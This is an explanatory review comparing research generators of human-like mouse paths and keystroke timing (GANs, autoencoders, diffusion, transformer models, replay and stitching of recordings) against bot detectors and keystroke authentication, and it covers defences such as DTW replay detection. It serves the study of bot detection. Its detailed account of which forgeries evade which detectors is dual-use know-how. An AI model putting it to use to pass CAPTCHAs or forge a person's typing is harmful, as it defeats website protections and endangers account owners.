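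The experiment gave the defender a GAN with the same design and settings as the attacker's. The researchers split 27 people who had browsed copies of Wikipedia pages into three groups of nine. The website trained its detector on human images from one group and on the output of its GAN, which was trained on another. The attacker trained its GAN on the third group. The detector caught 99.9% of the images from the website's GAN but only 45.2% of those from the attacker's. The detection rate for the attacker's images ranged from 13.9% to 69.3%, depending on how the groups were assigned.

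When the researchers repeated the experiment with digits people had drawn on phone screens, detection fell only from 99.5% to 93.7%. They attribute the larger drop in the mouse experiment to the greater variety of mouse movements on a website. The amount of data may also matter, since each group in the phone experiment had 200 people and about 8,000 images, while each group in the mouse experiment had nine people and between 367 and 561 images. A GAN trained on a few hundred images is likely to develop quirks, and a detector trained to spot them may miss those of another GAN. A website could train its detector on the output of many GANs, but Iliou and colleagues did not try that.

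The generated mouse images also tended to be simpler than the human ones, which suggests that the GAN did not cover the full range of human movement. A bot could not replay the images directly, because they do not record the order in which the cursor visited the points, and 56 by 56 pixels is too coarse to place a click. Iliou and colleagues propose that a bot could pick an image with suitable start and end points and use it as a guide, but they tested only the images.

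### Autoencoders, and detectors that know only people

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Antal, Buza and Fejer (2021), in *SapiAgent*, instead trained one to turn a straight line from start to target into a path like the one a person took. This deals with much of the endpoint problem, because the line includes the target. The paths may lack variety, though, because if the line is the network's only input, the same line always gives the same path.

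Kovács and Antal compared this autoencoder with the Bézier generator from the previous section and with TimeGAN, a GAN for sequences that adds supervised training to learn how each step follows from earlier ones. TimeGAN can only produce movements of a fixed length, so they set the length to 32 points, the average in their human data. The table gives the ROC-AUC of four detectors, each scoring ten movements at a time. A lower number means the movements were harder to tell from human ones.

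| Detector | Bézier curve | TimeGAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The autoencoder did best against all four detectors. TimeGAN beat the Bézier curves against three of them but did clearly worse against the fourth, so the ranking of generators can change with the detector even within one study.

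All four detectors had trained only on human movements, which makes them easier to fool. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, a detector trained this way was 60% accurate, while one that had also seen samples of the attack was 98% accurate. In *Generating Human-like Motion to Defeat Interaction-Based CAPTCHAs* (2022), 89.25% of 10,000 paths from a neural network passed as human, but the detector had trained only on human paths and used just two features, so the result reflects the detector's limits at least as much as the generator's quality.

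### Diffusion and DMTG

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise. During training, the program takes a human path x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

With aₜ = 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original coordinates plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture, at every level from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. To generate a new path, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Each run starts from different noise, so it produces a different path.

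*DMTG* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adapted this to cursor movement. Its Diffusion-based Mouse Trajectory Generator keeps the start and end points fixed and scatters the points between them at random around the middle. As the generator removes noise, the path becomes more orderly and, at the extreme, approaches a straight line. Liu and colleagues reason that human movement lies between the random path and the straight line, so the generator should stop partway.

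They describe the stopping point in terms of entropy, a measure of disorder. For points scattered in two dimensions according to a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the entropy is

H = log(2πe) + ½ log|Σ|

The determinant |Σ| grows as the points spread out. The researchers cannot calculate H directly, because they don't know how much of the random scatter remains in a given path. They use the length of the path instead, arguing that the shortest network of lines connecting a set of random points tends to get longer as the entropy rises. In practice, "entropy control" means choosing the ratio of path length to straight-line distance, which is the inverse of path efficiency, one of the oldest features in bot detection. A term in the training objective penalizes the network when the path's ratio differs from the one requested.

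The human data consisted of one million samples from SapiMouse, which Kovács and Antal also used, and from Open Images, which includes mouse traces people made while annotating pictures. Annotating a picture is a different task from clicking a button, so this data covers more kinds of human movement than the data in the other studies. Each generated path is a list of positions without times.

Liu and colleagues tested DMTG against ten detectors: a decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees and six neural networks. In one test they trained a separate detector for each of six generators, and in the other they trained a single detector on the pooled output of all six. They report that DMTG lowered detection accuracy by 4.75% to 9.73% on average. These figures appear to be the gaps between DMTG and Ghost Cursor, the rule-based tool that came second. With separate detectors, the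 average accuracy was 89.2% for DMTG and 94.0% for Ghost Cursor, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. The larger figure seems to come from the pooled detectors, which were right about 80% of the time for DMTG and 90% for Ghost Cursor.

DMTG is an improvement, but a detector trained on samples of its output still classified 87% to 92% of individual movements correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The pooled test is easier for DMTG because the detector has to handle six generators at once. Liu and colleagues consider that test closer to how online detectors work. They also say that DMTG came close to human pass rates on commercial CAPTCHAs, but they withhold the results for proprietary reasons, so the claim can't be assessed.

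In their tests of the other generators, separate detectors classified the *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* GAN's movements with more than 99% accuracy, higher than for Bézier curves, as Acien and colleagues also found. SapiAgent's movements were also easier to detect than Bézier curves for nine of the ten detectors, whereas Kovács and Antal found the opposite. The Bézier programs differed, but the detectors' training probably explains much of the reversal. Liu and colleagues observed that SapiAgent's output jittered at points that should have stayed still and did not start exactly where it should. A detector trained on samples of this output can learn to use such quirks to identify it, while one trained only on human movements may give them little weight but still detect an overly smooth curve.

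People accelerate differently when they push the mouse away than when they pull it back. DMTG reproduced this difference, but Liu and colleagues report that the GAN did not.

### A generator of whole pixels and milliseconds

The mouse generator that Nilforushan and colleagues published in November 2026, MouseGen, is a conditional variational autoencoder. Like an ordinary autoencoder, it compresses each recorded movement into a short list of numbers, z, and learns to rebuild the movement from them. Training also keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a movement, the program draws a random z from that distribution and decodes it. The model is "conditional" because the decoder also receives the displacement d from start to target and the number of steps L. Training minimizes

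−log p(movement | d, L, z) + λ × KL(q(z | movement) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is small when the decoder gives the recorded movement a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for z, written q, is from the standard normal distribution, and λ sets its weight. Training uses no discriminator, so the generator can't learn to exploit a particular discriminator's errors. The first term also works against mode collapse, because it becomes very large if the decoder gives almost no probability to a movement people often make.

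The decoder is a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, and it generates a movement much as those models generate text. It produces a time gap, then the horizontal and vertical distances, then the next time gap, basing each value on everything it has produced so far.

Browsers and recording software usually report whole pixels and whole milliseconds. A model with continuous output might produce a step of 2.37 pixels, and rounding it afterward doesn't guarantee the right proportion of steps of exactly 0, 1 or 2 pixels. A classifier could detect the difference near the target, where the cursor slows down and most steps are that small. MouseGen therefore treats each value as a choice among whole numbers and learns a probability for each number. Nilforushan and colleagues measured the benefit of discrete timing for their typing generator but don't report a similar test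 for the mouse.

To make every path end on target, they add up the generated steps, compare the total with the required displacement, and spread the difference equally:

new step = old step + (d − sum of all steps) / L

Suppose a 60-step movement should cover 300 pixels but covers only 294. The program adds 0.1 pixels to each step. It then rounds the cursor's position after each step, rather than the step lengths, so rounding errors don't accumulate. Six steps end up one pixel longer, and the cursor arrives at exactly 300. Spreading the correction evenly minimizes the sum of squared changes to the steps. But it alters slow steps as much as fast ones, so a large miss would most distort the careful movement near the target. The correction can be part of training, so that the network learns to produce paths that look right once corrected. If a path leaves the visible page, the program generates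 a new one. None of 12,000 generated movements crossed the boundary.

The test used the 11 features and the XGBoost classifier from the previous section. The classifier had scored 0.9999 against two rule-based tools, but it scored 0.72 against MouseGen, even though it had trained on MouseGen's output. Detectors trained only on human data scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than guessing.

A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.72 on single movements can still catch most bots if it combines scores across a visit. If the scores of people and bots follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector catches only about 7% of generated movements at a false-positive rate of 1%. If it adds up the scores of 20 independent movements, it catches about 91% of bots at the same false-positive rate. Real movements within one visit are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a generator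 has to make each movement very close to human to avoid detection over a whole visit.

The 0.72 also depends on the people in the comparison, as separate scores for the three people in the test set ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. When the researchers compared the same generator with the browsing recordings of Wang and colleagues, where events arrive less often, the score rose to 0.99. The task and the recording system both changed, so the cause is uncertain. The score probably rose partly because MouseGen had learned the event timing of one recording setup along with the movements of the people who used it.

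### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The table shows one main result for each experiment, and whether the detector had trained on samples of the generator.

| Study | Human data | Generator | Detector | Retrained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acien and colleagues | 58 people clicking eight buttons | GAN | Random forest | Yes | 99.7% accuracy |
| Iliou and colleagues | 27 people browsing | GAN for images | Convolutional network | No, but trained on another GAN of the same design | 45.2% of generated images caught |
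| Kovács and Antal | 120 people clicking shapes | TimeGAN | Local outlier factor, ten movements at a time | No | ROC-AUC 0.84 |
| Kovács and Antal | The same 120 people | Autoencoder | Local outlier factor, ten movements at a time | No | ROC-AUC 0.73 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 120 people, plus picture annotators | Diffusion model | Ten detectors | Yes | 87–92% accuracy |
| Nilforushan and colleagues | Mouse recordings, three people in the test | Variational autoencoder with a transformer | XGBoost | Yes | ROC-AUC 0.72 |

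The autoencoder's score of 0.73 and MouseGen's 0.72 are not directly comparable. The autoencoder was tested against a detector trained without its output, while MouseGen's detector had been trained with examples of MouseGen's output. Against detectors trained only on human data, MouseGen scored about 0.52, but those detectors judged single movements, whereas the autoencoder's detector had ten to judge. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and arithmetic can't correct for them.

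The metrics also differ. Accuracy and the 45.2% catch rate in the study by Iliou and colleagues depend on the chosen threshold, while ROC-AUC does not.

The human data may have the largest effect on detection scores. MouseGen's own scores span most of the possible range, from 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the detector and the recordings. Ghost Cursor has also been tested against different human data. An XGBoost classifier separated it from people almost perfectly in the test by Nilforushan and colleagues. In the test by Liu and colleagues, which used different features and different people, another XGBoost classifier was right 96% of the time.

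A fair ranking would run every generator against the same detectors and the same human recordings. Nilforushan and colleagues tried to include the earlier generators but could compare MouseGen only with rule-based tools. They asked twice in October 2026 for the generation code and data from *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* and had no reply by early November. They found no public implementation of DMTG and could not rebuild it from the published description.

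## How is human typing generated?

A program that types an email address has to get every character right, whereas a cursor can land anywhere on a button. The program also has to imitate people's typing speed and the way they pause, press keys before releasing the previous ones, and make and correct mistakes.

### What a typing record contains

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded the typing of 168,960 volunteers from a typing-test website. Each volunteer typed 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as possible, memorizing each one before typing it. The average inter-key interval was 239 ms overall, 122 ms for the fastest tenth of volunteers and 481 ms for the slowest tenth.

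Hold times varied much less, from an average of 104 ms for the fastest tenth to 129 ms for the slowest. A program therefore can't imitate a slow typist by stretching a fast typist's recording, because slowing it to a quarter of its speed would produce hold times of more than 400 ms.

The intervals also have a long tail, because most are short but a few contain a pause. Some of the variation depends on which keys the typist presses. Fast typists took an average of 109 ms between letters typed with different hands and 145 ms between two presses of the same letter. Slow typists were quicker when they repeated a letter (231 ms) than when they alternated hands (409 ms).

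Rollover made up 25% of key presses on average, but about 50% for the fastest tenth of typists and 8% for the slowest. The key presses overlapped by about 30 ms. Corrections with Backspace or Delete made up 6.3% of key presses, or about 2.3 per sentence. Fast typists used these keys less than slow typists.

In this invented example, a person types "cat". The person presses "a" before releasing "c", then hits "r" instead of "t" and corrects it.

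| Time (ms) | Event | Text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | press c | c |
| 105 | press a | ca |
| 120 | release c | ca |
| 215 | release a | ca |
| 290 | press r | car |
| 385 | release r | car |
| 640 | press Backspace | ca |
| 730 | release Backspace | ca |
| 880 | press t | cat |
| 985 | release t | cat |

Typing "cat" takes only six events, but this person produced ten. One of the five key presses is a rollover, with an overlap of 15 ms. The inter-key intervals are 105, 185, 350 and 240 ms, and the longest comes just before the correction, when the person notices the mistake. A program that only draws plausible intervals for the word's three letters would produce neither the mistake nor the pause.

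Several of the generators below learned from the recordings that Dhakal and colleagues published, so they imitate people quickly copying a memorized sentence. Someone composing a message or looking up a card number pauses for other reasons, which these recordings don't capture.

### Drawing each interval independently

The simplest statistical method treats every timing as a separate random draw. DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2023), in *BeCAPTCHA-Type*, built one such generator from the recordings of 100,000 of these volunteers. They call it the universal model because it pools everyone's typing. It estimates the distribution of each timing with a kernel density estimator:

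F(x) = (1/N) × Σ K(x − fⱼ)

The fⱼ are the N recorded values, and K is a narrow bell curve centered on each one. Drawing from F amounts to picking a recorded value at random and shifting it slightly. For every key, the generator draws a hold time and the gap between the key's release and the next press, then adds these up to get the time of each press and release. When the gap is negative, the next key is pressed before the current one is released, which is called rollover.

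Drawing each timing independently from recorded data reproduces its overall distribution, including the long tail, but loses the correlations between timings. Suppose half the recorded intervals come from a typist who always takes about 120 ms and half from one who always takes about 480 ms. Independent draws give the right average and histogram, but a forged session almost always mixes fast and slow intervals, while a real session is all fast or all slow. The chance that 20 independent draws all come from the same typist is about one in 500,000.

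The draws can also be incompatible. If the generator draws a hold time of 70 ms and then a gap of −90 ms, the second key goes down 20 ms before the first, which reverses the letters. The program has to reject or repair such combinations, which shifts the generated timings away from the intended distribution.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, tested a similar generator that draws each interval from the pooled intervals of human typists. For each session, Condrey divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.99 across human sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Across generated sessions, it averaged 0.70 and varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

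### Early forgeries of a particular person

The first experiments with forged typing were mostly about authentication. In *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries*, Stefan, Shu and Yao (2012) tested whether a program could pass as the owner of a computer. They asked 20 people to type web addresses, email addresses and a password 35 times each, and built two bots. GaussianBot drew each timing from a normal distribution, while NoiseBot added uniform random noise to an average. They calculated the averages for each character from the typing of the 19 people other than the target.

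The system accepted 1.5% of the forgeries as the owner's typing, compared with 4.2% of samples from human impostors in a separate test. Stefan and colleagues concluded that keystroke authentication was robust against these two bots. That result depends on several choices in the experiment. The attacker had no recordings of the target, the detector had trained on samples from the same bot, and the researchers had tuned the detector by hand for the best results.

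Many of the participants typed with rollover, meaning they pressed a key before releasing the previous one. Neither bot could do this, because the model behind them released each key before pressing the next. Stefan and colleagues thought criminals had little reason to write a bot that could, since infecting more computers would be easier. Later generators could produce rollover.

*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) describes later work. Serwadda and Phoha (2013) searched a larger collection of typing data for weaknesses that statistical attacks on authentication could exploit. Monaco and colleagues (2015) combined log-normal timing with hidden states meant to represent what the typist was thinking about. González and colleagues (2022) worked on both forgery and detection. They found that attackers with recordings of the target were more dangerous, and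 added a second check that rejects typing whose timing distribution is too smooth.

GaussianBot's failure to match one particular person's habits in 2012 doesn't show whether a bot detector would have caught it.

### Letter pairs and personal style

One improvement on independent draws is to take the keys into account. A second generator that Condrey tested uses

interval = μ + σz + c(k, k′)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for people in general, z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and c is a correction for the pair of keys k and k′. This makes some letter pairs faster than others, but by the same amount for every typist. The recordings of Dhakal and colleagues suggest that this is wrong, since repeating a letter is relatively slow for fast typists and relatively quick for slow ones.

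The normal distribution also poorly fits the intervals from one key press to the next. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the interval is normally distributed, fits the long tail better. If a typist's intervals are log-normal with a median of 160 ms and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural logarithmic scale, their mean is 192 ms, their standard deviation is 126 ms, and one in 100 is longer than 646 ms. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, one in 100 is longer than 485 ms, and about 6% are negative, which is impossible.

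The other improvement is to imitate one typist at a time. DeAlcala and colleagues' user-dependent model estimates separate timing distributions for each person, so a forged session no longer mixes the timings of fast and slow typists. The model still draws the timings independently and ignores which keys the person presses.

Combining the two is difficult because there is little data per person. Each volunteer pressed about 810 keys, but the 26 letters and the space bar alone make 729 possible pairs. If all pairs were equally common, a generator would have about one example of each per person. In practice, some pairs are more common than others, so the rare ones have no examples. Models that use several preceding keys need even more data.

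### Neural timing generators

A neural network can reduce this shortage by learning from many people and many key combinations at once. But it has to learn the distribution of times, not just a typical value. A network trained to minimize squared error would output the average time for each key, so every "e" would last equally long.

The neural generator of DeAlcala and colleagues instead takes a key as input and outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation. It then draws the time from that distribution. For a recorded time x, training minimizes

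−log p(x | parameters for that key)

so the network improves by giving higher probability to times that people actually produce. A separate network handles each kind of timing, and its only input is the key. Each draw therefore ignores the preceding times and the typist's style, so the generated sessions can mix typists just as the universal model's do.

Condrey trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the distribution of the next interval from all the earlier keys and intervals in the session. If a session begins with short intervals, such a network can make later short intervals more likely without a separate model of each person. In the sessions generated by Condrey's LSTM, the ratio of the intervals' standard deviation to their mean averaged 0.88, which was closer to the human value of 0.99 than the ratio for either of Condrey's simpler generators.

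Some researchers have used GANs to generate typing. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola, 2022) describes one trained on a single volunteer's typing to impersonate that volunteer. The generator received a numerical representation of a word and produced timings for it. The researchers then joined the words into longer sequences and tested them on TypeNet, a neural network that checks whether the same person typed two sequences.

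TypeNet matched the generated typing to the volunteer about 95% of the time, whether the words were in their original order or shuffled. But the test used only 20 generated sequences per comparison and one target, and TypeNet had trained on just 25 people. The researchers stopped training the GAN once its discriminator could correctly classify more than 85% of both real and generated samples. TypeNet had been trained to compare typists but not to tell people from programs, so the generated typing could pass its identity check even though the discriminator could usually classify it as synthetic.

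### Detecting forged timing

DeAlcala and colleagues compared their three generators on bot detection, where a forgery has to pass as human but not as a particular person. Each forged sample copied the keys from a real one and replaced only the times, so a detector could not use differences in the text. All samples were 30 keys long. The table gives the accuracy of two detectors, a random forest and an LSTM, which used only the times. Each detector was tested on the same type of forgery it was trained on.

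| Generator | Detector | 20 people in training | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Random forest | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Universal | LSTM | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| User-dependent | Random forest | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| User-dependent | LSTM | 50% | 51% | 93% |
| Neural | Random forest | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Neural | LSTM | 53% | 69% | 100% |

Each person contributed 15 human samples and 15 forged ones. With 20 people, the random forest misclassified 13% of the user-dependent test samples, and with 500 people it still misclassified 6%. The LSTM performed very poorly with little data but did about as well as the random forest once it had enough.

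The user-dependent generator's forgeries were the hardest to detect, even though, unlike the neural generator, it ignores which keys are pressed. DeAlcala and colleagues infer that keeping the timings consistent with each other matters more than matching them to the keys. The keys still help a detector that has enough data. With data from 500 people, the LSTM's accuracy against the user-dependent model rose from 93% to 99% when it also received the keys.

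A support vector machine trained only on human typing did no better than guessing against any of the generators. Results were less consistent for detectors trained on one generator and tested on another. A random forest trained on universal forgeries was 84% accurate against neural ones with 20 people in the training data, but only 51% accurate with 500. With more examples, it probably fit the universal model's quirks more closely, and the neural model did not share those quirks. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 48% to 99% in the same test. Detectors trained on neural forgeries worked well against universal ones. With 500 people in the training data, the random forest was 94% accurate and the LSTM was 100% accurate.

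The experiment did not test the effect of text length, since every sample had 30 keys. Lotto and colleagues varied the length in a study of USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. Their detectors used only hold times and the gaps between keys. They performed much better as the text grew from 10 to 70 keys, and the improvement mostly leveled off between 70 and 100. At 70 keys, random forests trained on the same generator they were tested against had an ROC-AUC above 0.9 in every case. Many things people type into web forms, such as names and passwords, are much shorter than 70 keys.

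Simple generators were sometimes harder to detect than complicated ones. Lotto and colleagues trained a random forest on a mixture of four kinds of forgery and tested it against about ten generators, including two GANs. It scored above 0.9 against the GANs but only about 0.71 against two simple samplers. One sampler draws hold times and gaps in pairs from real typing, and the other chooses each timing based on the one before.

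The low scores do not mean that the simple samplers imitate people better, because detectors trained specifically on either of them scored above 0.9. In the mixture, one of the samplers produced a fifth of the forged examples and the other produced none, while most were a different kind of forgery. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers split the data by session and the same person's typing could appear in both training and test. They also scored the generated timings without sending them through a USB device, which could add or hide signs of forgery.

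A detector trained to recognize only crude bots can fail almost completely on other bots. Condrey, who works at the company Writerslogic, studied systems that use typing behavior to check whether a student really wrote an essay. Five classifiers learned to distinguish people perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.000) from programs that drew the intervals between keystrokes uniformly from 30 to 80 ms. But they classified at least 99.8% of the sessions from each of Condrey's three generators as human.

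The training task had been too easy because the ratio of standard deviation to mean was at most 0.27 for the crude bots and at least 0.44 for people, so any cutoff between those values separated the two. A stricter cutoff of 0.70 catches 92% of the sessions generated with letter-pair corrections, 48% of those generated with independent draws and 26% of those generated by the LSTM. It also rejects 5.9% of human sessions, which is too many for most websites. These figures come from a single feature, and a detector retrained on the generated sessions could combine several.

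### Generating the keys along with the times

All these generators need a list of keys before they can add the times. If the list contains only the letters of the target text, the generated typing has no mistakes. If it comes from a human recording, the program can type only what that person typed. KeyboardGen, the keyboard model that Nilforushan and colleagues published in November 2026, also generates the key events, including mistakes and corrections.

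For a target text x, it models a sequence of key events e and the time gaps Δ between them as

p(e, Δ | x) = ∫ p(z) × p(e | x, z) × p(Δ | e, z) dz

To type a text, the program draws a list of random numbers, z, that represents a typing style. One transformer uses z and the text to generate the key events, and another uses z and those events to generate the gaps between them. Like the researchers' mouse generator, the model learns z the way a variational autoencoder does.

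The two parts share z because the order of the keys and their timing depend on each other. For example, fast typists use more rollover and make fewer corrections. With separate styles, the first transformer could produce the heavily overlapping keys of a fast typist, and the second could time them like a slow typist's. Each transformer's output might look human on its own, but few people would type with that combination.

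The first transformer chooses one event at a time. It tracks how much of the text is correct so far, how many wrong characters follow, and which keys are down. A mask removes impossible events, such as releasing a key that is already up. Suppose that after the person in the example has typed "car" and released "r", the model gives a weight of 6 to pressing Backspace, 2 to pressing "t" without noticing the mistake, and 2 to releasing "a". The mask removes the last option because "a" is already up. The probability of Backspace becomes 6/8, or 75%, and the probability of "t" becomes 25%.

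The mask allows wrong keys because people press them, so it can't guarantee that the final text is right. In a test on 18,930 texts outside the training data, KeyboardGen reproduced 18,895 (99.82%) exactly on the first attempt. A program can check the planned keys before sending them and generate a new sequence if they would produce the wrong text, so the remaining failures need not matter much.

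For each gap between two successive events, the second transformer predicts a mixture of several log-normal distributions, which allows for both quick sequences and long pauses. In the "cat" example, the first three gaps are 105, 15 and 95 ms. The key events are already in order and no gap can be negative, so the timing can't change the order of the letters. As in the mouse generator, each whole number of milliseconds has its own probability, which the model calculates here as the share of the distribution that falls in a 1-ms interval.

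Nilforushan and colleagues tested KeyboardGen on typing data from Dhakal and colleagues, using different people and different texts for training and testing. An XGBoost classifier trained on KeyboardGen's output scored an ROC-AUC of 0.68. The same type of classifier scored 0.998 against HumanTyping, an open-source typing simulator, and 0.999 against CloakBrowser's Humanize option. Detectors trained only on human typing scored 0.61 and 0.64 against KeyboardGen, and one trained only on the two rule-based tools scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

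Removing the shared style variable, which was meant to keep a typist's habits consistent, made the forgeries easier to detect, raising the ROC-AUC by 0.076. Replacing the whole-millisecond probabilities with a continuous distribution raised it by 0.041. The larger effect of the style variable agrees with what DeAlcala and colleagues inferred from the success of their user-dependent model.

The comparison with HumanTyping is somewhat unfair because the version tested did not model hold times. A classifier could detect it from that alone, so the 0.998 result may be weak evidence of how well it imitates other aspects of human typing.

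The 0.68 also depends on what the classifier measured. Its 19 features summarize a whole text, and include the mean and spread of the intervals and hold times, the rollover ratio, the typing speed, and how often and how quickly the typist corrects mistakes. They don't capture which letters were slow or the order of the long and short intervals, so a generator could match all 19 and still get the timing of letter pairs wrong. DeAlcala and colleagues trained an LSTM on the sequence, and given enough data, it detected all three of their generators with at least 93% accuracy. Such a detector might do better than 0.68 against KeyboardGen, but Nilforushan and colleagues don't report testing one.

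## Can recorded human movement simply be replayed?

When a bot replays a recording of a person, a detector that evaluates one cursor movement at a time has little evidence of automation, because a person produced the slowdown near the button and the small correction at the end.

A detector can still catch the bot if it uses the same recording twice, or uses it on a page with a different layout, where the cursor may hover over an empty margin because the original page had a menu there. The software that delivers the input can also reveal the bot, as happened when Choudhary and colleagues sent replays through Playwright.

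### Copied, adapted and stitched recordings

In an exact replay, a program repeats every event of a recorded visit at the same positions and with the same timing. *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots* (Sadeghpour, 2023) describes a research tool that does this in an ordinary browser.

Exact replay works only while the page stays the same. If a button moves by 50 pixels, the click may miss it. Sadeghpour proposes that sites randomize their pages, and considers this defense particularly hard to overcome. That is plausible for a program that repeats fixed coordinates, but a program that can find the button can adjust the recorded movement to reach it.

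One way to adjust a recording is to rotate and scale the path until it runs from the new start to the new target. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, do this for finger swipes on phones:

p′ = s × R(θ) × (p − p₀) + q₀

Here p is a recorded point, p₀ is the start of the recording and q₀ is the new start. R(θ) rotates the path by the angle between the old and new directions, and s is the new distance divided by the old one.

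Suppose a recorded movement runs 300 pixels to the right from (100, 100), and the new one should run 360 pixels straight down from (200, 500). The recorded point (250, 110) is 150 pixels along the path and 10 pixels to one side. Rotating the movement a quarter turn and scaling it by 1.2 puts that point 180 pixels along and 12 to the side, at (188, 680).

If a recorded movement is stretched by 20% and its time stamps stay the same, every speed, every acceleration and the size of the final correction also grow by 20%. Under Fitts's law a longer movement should take more time, but the stretched recording takes no longer than the original. Rotating a recording can cause another mismatch by turning a pull of the mouse into a push, which has a different acceleration. Zhu and colleagues limit such distortions by starting from a recording with a similar distance and direction.

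A program can also join pieces of several recordings, which gives it many more combinations than it has recordings, but the speeds should match where the pieces meet. If one piece ends at 800 pixels per second and the next starts at 200, with points 8 ms apart, the cursor appears to brake at 75,000 pixels per second squared. That is about ten times the peak acceleration of the minimum-jerk movement described earlier. Joining the pieces where the cursor is at rest avoids the jump. However, if the pieces come from different people, the visitor's habits and the rate at which the mouse reports events may change in the middle of a visit.

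*SCRAP* (2020), a paper on "synthetically composed replay attacks", tests an attack of this kind on authentication by mouse movement and compares it with adversarial attacks, which alter the input to exploit a model's errors. The replay attack transferred better between types of model and was harder to defend against. A likely reason is that an adversarial change exploits the quirks of a particular model, while recorded movement resembles what every model has been trained to accept. A bot detector, unlike an authentication system, might accept pieces of movement recorded from anyone.

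Recorded typing is harder to adapt because it contains particular keys, but attackers can reuse it for a password, which stays the same between logins. *Securing keystroke dynamics from replay attacks* describes attackers who intercept a user's typing during a login and resend it, unchanged or slightly altered, to impersonate them.

### How a site can find a copy

A site has to compare new traces with old ones to spot a reused recording. Comparing them point by point works badly, because a short delay shifts every later point. Dynamic time warping (DTW) solves this by allowing one point in a trace to match several points in the other.

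In this invented example, the numbers are horizontal cursor positions in pixels. The copy arrives slightly late, and the page fails to record one of its points.

| Trace | Positions |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 10, 50, 90, 100 |
| Delayed copy | 0, 0, 10, 50, 100 |
| Another person's movement | 0, 30, 60, 85, 100 |

Compared point by point, the copy differs from the original by 0 + 10 + 40 + 40 + 0 = 90 pixels. The other person's movement differs by only 35 pixels, so by this measure the wrong trace is the closer match.

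DTW fills in a table with a row for each point of the first trace, a, and a column for each point of the second, b:

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min(D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1))

Each entry is the smallest total difference between the first i points of one trace and the first j points of the other. The three options inside the minimum let the second trace wait, let the first one wait, or move both forward. For a path on a screen, the straight-line distance between the two points replaces |aᵢ − bⱼ|. The table for the original (rows) and the delayed copy (columns) looks like this:

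| | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| **10** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 130 |
| **50** | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| **90** | 150 | 150 | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| **100** | 250 | 250 | 210 | 90 | 10 |

The DTW distance is the bottom-right entry, 10. DTW pairs the original's 0 with each of the copy's points until the copy starts moving, and the two then match at 10 and 50. The whole distance comes from the point missing from the copy, because the original's 90 has to pair with the copy's 100. Pairing points this way doesn't reduce the distance to the other person's movement, which stays at 35, so DTW correctly identifies the copy.

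Comparing a visit with stored traces can reveal a replay only if the site has stored the original or an earlier copy. A recording made elsewhere and used once has no match in the archive, so its distance to the nearest stored trace should be about the same as any new visitor's. An attacker with 10,000 such recordings could make 10,000 visits before repeating one, but a program that picks recordings at random would probably repeat one within about 120 visits.

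Rotating and scaling a recorded movement also hides the copy from a direct comparison. The site can respond by giving every trace the same start, direction and length before comparing them. But most movements toward a button are nearly straight, so this also makes different people's movements look more alike and raises the risk of false alarms.

### How closely do people repeat themselves?

Someone who checks a bank balance every morning clicks the same buttons in the same order, so flagging repetition requires knowing how closely a person can reproduce an earlier visit. Sadeghpour criticizes the two earlier studies of replay bots for assuming that real visitors never produce similar sessions.

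Sadeghpour and Vlajic (2023), in *ReMouse Dataset*, collected repeated sessions from 100 workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker played a simple mouse game repeatedly for five minutes. Every round had six steps involving left clicks, right clicks and dragging, and a script checked for events every 30 ms. The researchers treated each round as a session and calculated DTW distances between sessions. They divided each distance by the time taken because longer rounds have more points, which would otherwise make them look more different.

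The closest two rounds by the same person were a distance of 20.38 apart, and the closest two by different people were 21.94 apart. Identical rounds would have a distance of 0, and Sadeghpour later measured 0 between recorded sessions and their exact replays on the same test site. In this data, any threshold between 0 and 20 would separate exact copies from genuine repeats.

Two strangers' sessions, at a distance of 21.94, were closer together than any player's own consecutive rounds. The distance between each player's closest consecutive rounds ranged from 64 for the most consistent player to about 2,400 for the least. These figures contradict the paper's statement that no two people's sessions are closer together than any two sessions by one person. DTW can therefore suggest that a session is a copy, but a small distance is poor evidence that the same person produced both sessions.

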